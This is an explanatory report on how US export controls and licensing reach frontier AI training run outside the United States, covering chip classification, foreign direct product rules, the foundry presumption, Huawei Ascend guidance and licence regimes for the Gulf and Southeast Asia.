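# US federal reach over frontier AI training abroad: export controls and reporting duties

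## Why training abroad raises a question of federal reach

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technology may leave the country, where they may go and who may use them. Since October 2022 they have covered the chips on which developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer can train a model on computers in one country while its engineers, its owners and the finished model are in others. To learn about such training, set conditions on it or stop it, the federal government must therefore find some part of it that US law governs.

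An offshore training run trains an AI model on computers outside the United States, whoever owns the computers or the model. The runs of most concern produce frontier models, the most capable models of their time. US rules have used 10^26 training operations (single arithmetic steps) as the threshold for identifying these models.

### What a training run needs

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, until the model predicts its training data well. For a frontier model, this takes a great many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It used 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 households. Power needs were doubling every year. On that trend, the leading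 system of late 2026 would draw about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

Chips and power have to be in the same place, and developers go abroad largely to get both sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, modelled site choice and found that how quickly a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the US price of power to open a year earlier. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) came top of its country ranking.

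Engineers can write the code, start the training run and monitor it over a network from the United States. Only the technicians who replace failed parts need to be near the machines. The weights must be in the foreign computers' memory during training, but afterwards the developer can copy them to California as a file and delete the foreign original.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to chip ownership data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. A single training run can therefore involve a landlord from one country, a cloud company from another and a developer from a third.

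### Where the computing is

Most AI computing power is in the United States, and the American share is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

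These figures count all AI chips, including those that serve finished models to users, so they do not show where frontier training happens. Smuggling also makes them less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the chips located abroad also belong to five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

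A small foreign share does not make the legal question small, because a frontier run needs one large site and several countries plan sites of that size. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more outside the United States, China and Europe:

| Country | Announced projects (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 | 5 |
| India | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3, 1 | 4 |
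| Canada | 2.4, 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 1.5, 1 | 2.5 |

An announcement does not guarantee that a project will be built, and the forecast itself gives such projects a higher risk of failure than those in the United States or Europe.

The Emirati project is the furthest along and the most closely tied to the U.S. government. The presidents of both countries attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the planned 5 GW campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

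War has since changed the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). By September, the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). This makes training harder, since large runs work best when the chips sit close together. The first 200 MW were due in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that they were almost finished, but The National's article described progress as unclear. Even that first block would draw two thirds of the power that Colossus drew in March 2025.

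### Who trains abroad

A US firm may train models at a foreign site, as OpenAI could at Stargate UAE. The developer, most of its staff and the chip designer would be American, but the building and power supply would be foreign.

A foreign firm may train on US chips in its own country or a neighbour's. An Emirati or French developer that buys Nvidia servers may have no American staff or investors, and the hardware can be the training run's only connection to the United States.

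The hardest case is a firm from a country to which the United States restricts sales of advanced chips, usually China, that rents computing power in a third country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that such firms have been able to use these chips by renting capacity in places including Southeast Asia. The chips never enter China, and the firm never possesses them.

### What a state can attach its law to

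A government can apply its law based on where an activity happens, the nationality of the people and firms who do it, what they use, or where they sell the result. Its authority is strongest within its own territory. In the United States, a federal court can order a developer to produce its records and federal agents can search its building, but in Abu Dhabi the agents would need the host government's consent. An American company and its American engineers can still owe duties under US law at a foreign site because of their nationality.

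The reach of export law depends mainly on the item. A chip subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the federal rules on goods, software and technology that leave the United States or stay under its jurisdiction abroad, remains subject to them after it leaves the country. Even a chip made in Taiwan can be subject to them if its maker used US technology or equipment. The US market also gives the federal government leverage over any developer who wants American customers, but mostly after training, when there is a model to sell.

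One government seldom has all of these points of leverage. The *AI supply chain country report* (2026), by the Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov, compares the positions of 47 countries and territories in the AI supply chain. It separates activities linked to firms headquartered in a country from activities on its soil. Swiss companies are linked to nine recorded positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link alone gives a government control. At Stargate UAE, the Emirates have the land, the electricity and the lead builder, while the United States has the chip designer and the American partners.

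Congress could have used territory and nationality to license frontier training directly, but as of late November 2026 no federal statute required a developer to obtain a licence before training a frontier model, at home or abroad. Presidential policy leaned away from such requirements. The White House's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, restated the aim of removing barriers to the industry. Its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejected "overly burdensome regulation" while acknowledging new national security concerns. The accord that technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, reported in Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is voluntary.

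Federal reach over a training run abroad therefore depends heavily on export law, which Congress and the Commerce Department designed to govern shipments. Its tests concern the chip, the destination and the user. The danger a model might pose is mostly a reason for writing a rule, and exporters seldom have to measure it.

### How the export regulations work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations govern three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes its end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item stays in the same place.

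Suppose that a supplier wants to send a server full of advanced Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The supplier has to work through these steps:

1. Classification. The supplier finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that shows which controls apply. Advanced chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so the server is a 4A090 item. Most ordinary commercial goods have no specific code and usually need no licence.
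2. Destination. BIS sorts countries into groups by the kind of concern they raise: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, by a TechCrunch count that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays. Advanced chips need a licence for all three groups, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are in D:4. Malaysia is in none of them, but BIS added a licence requirement for it and four other countries in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.
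3. End user. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, the server needs a licence even when the buyer's own premises are in Malaysia. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties who face licence requirements of their own.
4. End use. Some purposes set off a licence requirement wherever the item is going. Since 19 November 2026 one of them has been use in a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), known here as the remote access rule.
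5. Licence or exception. The supplier checks whether the EAR already excuse the shipment. The Malaysian requirement, for example, does not apply to a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports monthly to BIS. Without such an excuse the supplier applies for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions.
6. Penalty. ECRA allows fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a violator from exporting.

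Suppliers carry out most of these steps themselves, and BIS may never see a shipment that needs no licence, so much depends on what the supplier knew. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to investigate. BIS can also settle the question by sending a company an "is informed" notice, which tells it that a particular transaction needs a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if a data centre abroad changes how it uses its chips, it may need a new authorisation for them, even if they were installed years ago.

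The scheme puts the duty on whoever ships, passes on or repurposes the item. A developer who rents time on someone else's machines does none of these. For years, BIS guidance held that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The firm therefore doubts that ECRA supports every part of the new rule.

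### "Super Intelligence" in official texts

Recent federal documents use a different name for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in November, using the term "SI chips" in its press release for the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

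The order did not change the underlying law. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, SI has the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations. The order also called for a proposed new statutory definition within 60 days, which only Congress could enact. "AI" below covers both terms.

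### Main dates, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues controls on advanced computing chips and on supercomputer and chip-making end uses.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens them in two rules, one of them the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which calls for reports on large training runs.
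- 5 December 2024: BIS extends its rules on foreign-made items in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS publishes new due-diligence duties for chip foundries in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
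- 23 January 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule.
- January 2026: BIS allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a change that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) analyses.
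- 19 November 2026: the remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

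## How US jurisdiction follows an AI chip abroad

The supplier in the Malaysian example could begin with classification because its server was already subject to the EAR. BIS cannot require a licence to ship an item that is not subject to the EAR, whoever buys it and whatever they train on it. A chip outside the United States can be subject to the EAR because it is of American origin, contains American parts, or was made using American technology or machines.

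### Origin, content and direct products

A chip made in the United States is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. This rule covers few AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes most of them in Taiwan. The company began producing some of Nvidia's accelerators in Arizona only in late 2025.

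A foreign-made product also comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a de minimis share of its value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran and North Korea. A part counts only if it would need a licence for that destination. For example, a Korean firm might build $60,000 of American-made accelerators into a server worth $100,000. The server is subject to the EAR if it is going to the UAE, where such accelerators need a licence, because its controlled content is 60%, but the accelerators do not count if it is going to France, where they need none.

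Under the remote access rule, a reexporter can no longer rely on the de minimis limit if it has reason to know that the foreign-made product will be put to a data centre use that the rule restricts, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Most accelerators come under the EAR through a foreign direct product rule, which puts an item made abroad under the regulations because US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. A "direct product" is the immediate result of using technology or software, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The rule may cover an item that is made entirely outside the United States, contains no American parts and never enters the country. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law-firm article, calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

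### The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h)

The EAR contain several foreign direct product rules, each with its own list of products and destinations. The one for AI chips is § 734.9(h). The November 2024 text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets three tests, and a chip must meet all three.

1. Technology or equipment. The chip must be the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 19 listed ECCNs for electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is itself a direct product of such US technology or software, or that has a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential American-designed machine is therefore enough, even if its maker built the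 machine in another country.
2. Product. The result must be a listed item: an advanced chip (3A090), a computer or assembly containing one (4A090), or the technology for either. The list also includes ".z" items, which have their main classification elsewhere, for example because they perform encryption, but also meet the advanced chip criteria.
3. Destination or party. In the 2024 version, the person shipping the chip had to know that it was going to a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or into a computer that was going there. Countries that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners, were exempt. The test was also met anywhere in the world if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country was the purchaser, a consignee or the end user.

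A chip that meets all three tests is subject to the EAR, but whether its shipment needs a licence depends on separate rules about destination, end user and end use.

BIS has changed the scope of the rule, mostly the third test, several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS creates the rule, together with one for supercomputers. It covers advanced chips going to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS extends it to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. |
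| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged alongside accelerators, to 3A090. Separate new rules cover foreign-made chip-making equipment. |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule makes the scope worldwide. |
| November 2026 | BIS rescinds the diffusion rule but keeps the worldwide scope. |

Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) lists two new direct product rules in the original package and an expansion of the existing one for companies on the Entity List. Unlike § 734.9(h), the supercomputer rule and the Entity List rule cover almost any product made with the listed technology, but the first applies only to a narrow use and the second only to named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the October 2023 extension. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing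 Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the extension was meant to stop companies from countries of concern from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries.

The worldwide scope matters for chips in countries such as Malaysia. Under the 2024 text, an accelerator that went from Taiwan to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could fall outside the EAR, and BIS would then have had no basis for objecting if the buyer rented the chip to a Chinese developer. The January 2025 change closed that gap, but it was part of a rule that BIS said four months later it would not enforce. The National Law Review (2026) confirms that BIS retained the worldwide version in November 2026. Without that version, the new control on remote access would not have covered many chips in the countries where Chinese firms rent computing power.

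### Which chips count

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP). A chip trains a model largely by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate. TPP is calculated as:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each step. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and multiplying by it prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using less precise numbers. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

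The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count toward this area.

Nvidia rates the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its die measures 814 square millimetres.

- TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
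- Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The thresholds, as given in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), are:

| ECCN | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

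The H200 exceeds both 3A090.a thresholds by a factor of about 3.3. High-bandwidth memory has its own paragraph, 3A090.c.

BIS added performance density in October 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer cut the H200 into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its performance density would still be 19.4, so it would remain a 3A090.a chip.

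The same rule dropped a test based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had responded to that test by selling Chinese customers versions of its accelerators with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

Newer accelerators are far above the thresholds. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300. A rack of 72 B300s totals 3,888,000. These figures are based on the manufacturer's claimed peak speed, which real training runs never reach.

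### From California to the Gulf

Suppose a Californian company designs an accelerator like the H200, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, a contractor in Mexico builds it into a server, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi installs the server.

The first export happens when the designer sends the design files to Taiwan, because the files count as technology. They come under 3E001, the ECCN for chip technology. BIS normally requires no licence to send this technology to Taiwan, but the designer must still classify the files correctly, check who will receive them and keep records for five years.

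The foundry makes the chip with American equipment, which brings the finished chip under § 734.9(h). Although the foundry is a foreign company operating abroad, US law then requires it to determine whether the chip is a 3A090 item. Whoever ships the chip to Mexico is reexporting it and must check the destination, the buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent. Shipping to Mexico requires no licence, but shipping to a contractor there with a Chinese parent does. The shipper can give the contractor a certificate stating that the chip is subject to the EAR. BIS provides a model certificate but does not require its use or accept it as a substitute for other checks.

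In Mexico, the accelerator becomes part of a 4A090 server but stays under US jurisdiction. The National Law Review notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains subject to them when built into a foreign-made board or server. Sending the server to Abu Dhabi is another reexport. The UAE is in group D:4, so the contractor, or whoever else makes the reexport, needs a licence or another authorisation from BIS.

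The data centre operator in Abu Dhabi must follow any conditions attached to that authorisation. Selling the server to another Emirati company is a transfer (in-country), and sending it to Saudi Arabia is a reexport. Either may need a new licence, and so may a change to a restricted end use. WilmerHale notes that under the remote access rule, this responsibility falls on anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

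Jurisdiction continues through all these sales because it depends on where the chip came from and how the foundry made it, which a change of owner does not alter. BIS needs neither a contract with the Emirati operator nor the continued involvement of an American seller. If a foreign owner ignores the rules, BIS can add it to the Entity List or deny it US exports, which would cut it off from further American chips and spare parts.

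New duties arise, however, only when someone ships, transfers or repurposes the chip. An operator that keeps a server and uses it within the authorisation can run one training job after another without asking BIS again. BIS can also have jurisdiction over a chip without knowing where it is. For example, the chips that smugglers have moved into China are still subject to the EAR.

### The foundry presumption

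The California example assumes that the designer describes its chip honestly, but a designer working for a restricted company has a reason not to. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

Until then, foundries had relied on customers' technical descriptions and a warning sign in the EAR known as Red Flag 19. It told them to investigate any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged several weaknesses in this approach:

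- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also meet the 3A090 thresholds.
- A customer can order a die just under the limit and have a separate packaging company combine it into a more powerful product.
- A foundry's contract may forbid it to examine the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.

Under the new rule, BIS now presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process (16/14 nanometres or below, or with three-dimensional transistors) is a 3A090.a data centre chip. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to ship such a chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption. BIS chose tests that the companies can check. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packager.

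There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a BIS list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorized" one.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list of approved packagers gives an equivalent attestation.

In November 2026, BIS closed both attestation routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five countries it added that month (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). These designers must generally be approved or authorised. Morrison Foerster also describes the change as a narrowing of the foundry rule.

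A separate provision now requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if it was made with an advanced process for a designer who is neither approved nor authorised. Designers outside Taiwan and the allied countries in groups A:1 and A:5 cannot qualify as authorised. According to Holland & Knight, this immediately disrupts Israeli chip designers unless BIS has already approved them. The rule therefore restricts companies in a friendly country to block a route that mainly concerns China.

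The presumption makes it harder for a restricted developer to get around the controls on Nvidia and its competitors by designing its own accelerator, having a Taiwanese foundry make it under a misleading description and installing it in a third country for training.

### Where jurisdiction over the chip ends

Training a model on a chip subject to the EAR does not by itself make the model subject to the EAR. Section 734.9(h) lists chips, computers and the technology for making them, but not model weights. BIS needed a separate direct product rule to cover weights produced abroad, and it removed that rule in November 2026. If a French company trains a model on licensed H200s in Abu Dhabi and then copies the weights to Paris, the copy does not need a chip licence because the chips have not moved.

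Section 734.9(h) also does not cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds, however many a developer connects, or chips made without any of the listed US technology, software or equipment. BIS has treated the second kind as rare. In its view, exceeding the October 2022 thresholds without American technology and tools is extremely difficult because American design software and manufacturing equipment are so widespread. The December 2024 rules on chip-making equipment were partly an attempt to keep it difficult.

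### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend series is the main alternative to US-designed accelerators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2025 warning that using advanced Chinese chips risks violating US export controls. The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

It relies on General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR that forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, service, use or otherwise deal with an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS's argument runs as follows:

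1. The makers of these chips probably used US software or equipment, so the chips are probably subject to the EAR.
2. The companies behind them have their headquarters in China, so producing or transferring the chips required a licence.
3. BIS presumes that no one obtained one, so a violation has probably already occurred.
4. Anyone who now uses such a chip, in any country, may be breaking General Prohibition 10.

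The US rule on Huawei's Ascend chips goes further than the ordinary chip rules, because simply using one can be a violation. An Emirati data centre that trained a model on Ascend chips would risk losing its access to Nvidia chips.

The guidance solves only part of the problem, however. It depends on a presumption about how the chips were made, and a Chinese production line that used no American tools would defeat that presumption. The guidance is also a much greater threat to a company that wants American goods than to a Chinese company that BIS has already cut off.

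### Can Ascend chips support frontier training?

Public evidence already shows that large training runs on Huawei's Ascend chips are feasible. In April 2025, Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Using a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 marker for a frontier model. The evidence cited here dates mostly from 2025, and Huawei has since planned new generations of the chip, so it probably understates what is possible now.

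Other developers had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia chips after persistent technical problems. It kept using Ascend chips to run the finished model, which is less demanding because fewer chips need to work together.

Huawei's limited supply is a separate constraint. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Some private analysts estimated several times more. Huawei's 910C has a reported speed of 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 12,800, about four fifths of an H100's. By Kessler's figure, Huawei's output for the year equaled at most about 160,000 H100s, a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all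 the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Even that supply would have been enough for one frontier run. At 30% of peak speed, about 54,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. So the obstacles in 2025 were mostly software, reliability and demand for the chips from other uses. Outside China, the limit was that Huawei had few chips to export. If Huawei exports more, developers in third countries will have hardware for which US jurisdiction rests on the May 2025 presumption.

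## Licences and conditions for chips sent to the Gulf and other destinations

BIS can require a licence for any chip subject to the EAR, but does not require one for every country. The destination rules for advanced chips, in § 742.6 of the EAR on "regional stability", determine which shipments BIS reviews in advance. A licence lets BIS set terms for a foreign data centre before the chips arrive.

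### Which destinations need a licence

In June 2026, § 742.6 still contained the diffusion rule's requirement for a licence to send the strongest chips to any country, including close allies (eCFR, *Regional stability*, 2026). BIS had promised not to enforce this, but Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* describes later guidance that the separate requirement for companies from Macau and D:5 countries still applied because it predated the diffusion rule.

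The remote access rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the older one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The older requirement exempts countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that needed a licence before November, to which the rule added five.

| Destination | Does an advanced chip need a licence? | Reason |
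|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran | Yes | D:5 |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | D:4 |
| UAE | Yes, unless the transaction involves only approved entities | Separate Emirati scheme |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or ultimate parent and the monthly reports are made | Diversion risk |
| India, South Korea, Canada, Japan, most of Europe | No | A:5 |

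The separate controls on end users and end uses apply in every row.

Much of the computing power planned outside the United States is therefore in countries where BIS does not routinely review chip exports. Of the 23.6 GW in the large announced projects listed earlier, 12.6 GW is in India, South Korea and Canada. An Indian company with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers could buy enough Nvidia chips for a frontier training run without applying to BIS for a licence.

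### The United Arab Emirates since July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the UAE from groups D:4 and D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and added it to A:5. D:4 therefore no longer triggers a licence requirement for the server bound for Abu Dhabi in the earlier example. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4.

Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS treated advanced computing items separately. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes company-by-company approval. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the rule identifies parties that may receive certain advanced computing items without a licence or licence exception. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* warns that headlines suggested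 much broader access than the rule gives.

Law firms disagree about what happened to this scheme in November. Holland & Knight reports that the remote access rule imposes a licence requirement on the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) list only the five other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also names only those five in the rule's summary.

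The structure of § 742.6 suggests how both accounts can be right. Once BIS deleted the worldwide requirement, exports to a country in A:5 would have needed no licence, so BIS had to write a separate clause to keep the July scheme in force. That clause is most likely the requirement that Holland & Knight reports. On this reading, the November rule preserved an existing Emirati requirement and added five new countries. In any case, an exporter should assume that a chip for the UAE needs a licence unless every party is approved.

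US ownership appears to give chip recipients less of an advantage in the UAE than in Malaysia. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of US AI companies, to consider asking BIS to approve them. A Malaysian recipient with a US parent is exempt without such approval.

Under the July scheme, BIS examines an Emirati buyer once, when it considers adding the buyer to the list, and may then not need to review each later purchase of chips for training.

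### The five countries added in November 2026

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted to users or places the rules do not allow. The National Law Review notes that the four Southeast Asian countries regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Singapore had previously been treated favourably because it is in Country Group A:6.

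The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and penalties for the companies involved.

The exclusion for American companies depends on ownership. If Amazon sends servers to a subsidiary in Malaysia, the shipment needs no licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American. A Malaysian company that buys the same servers for a site next door needs one, even if it plans to rent them all to Amazon, unless Amazon itself qualifies as the end user. The distinction reflects BIS's concern about who controls the chips, rather than any difference in what the two sites might train.

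The excluded shipments must be reported monthly under § 743.10 of the EAR. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor files the report, whereas Katten writes that the US-headquartered recipient must do so. Morrison Foerster's version fits the EAR's usual approach of placing the duty on the party that moves the item. The supplier will need information from the recipient anyway, and the two can settle by contract who provides it.

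The reports fill a gap in what the government knows. A company that exports a server from the United States normally files shipping data with US customs, but no such filing exists for a server that goes straight from Taiwan or Mexico to Malaysia, because it never enters the United States. Most AI servers travel by such routes. The reports still give BIS little insight into training. A report can show that an American company has added capacity in Johor, but BIS would need another source to learn whether the company is training a model there or answering customers' questions.

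### How a licence governs a site after delivery

A licence application names the buyer, the final recipient, the end user, the quantity and the intended use. An approval covers only what the application described, and BIS can attach conditions. General Prohibition 9 of the EAR forbids anyone from violating the terms of a licence, so a condition remains enforceable after the chips are in use.

Licence conditions can govern a site's daily operations. BIS seldom publishes individual licences, but the January 2026 policy on sales to China is public in the Federal Register and requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A licence for a Gulf data centre could require similar customer screening, guards and cameras, or regular inventories.

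Some duties apply even when chips need no licence. Under the remote access rule, according to the National Law Review, a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient that switching later to the restricted data centre use will need BIS authorisation.

If an operator breaks a licence condition, BIS's main options are to revoke the licence, fine the operator or stop future shipments. Stopping shipments is often the most serious threat, because the owner will want the next generation of chips within a few years. None of these measures switches off chips already installed. If an operator decided that finishing a training run mattered more than future American chips, BIS would need the host government to intervene.

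### What is public about the Gulf authorisations

Public figures for chip exports to the Gulf come from a mix of licences BIS has granted, diplomatic understandings and companies' purchasing plans. The largest Emirati figure, which Reuters reported in May 2025, was part of a preliminary understanding between the US and UAE governments. The largest Saudi figure comes from Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

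| Date | Arrangement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE understanding | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| September 2025 | Licences for Microsoft's use in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip |
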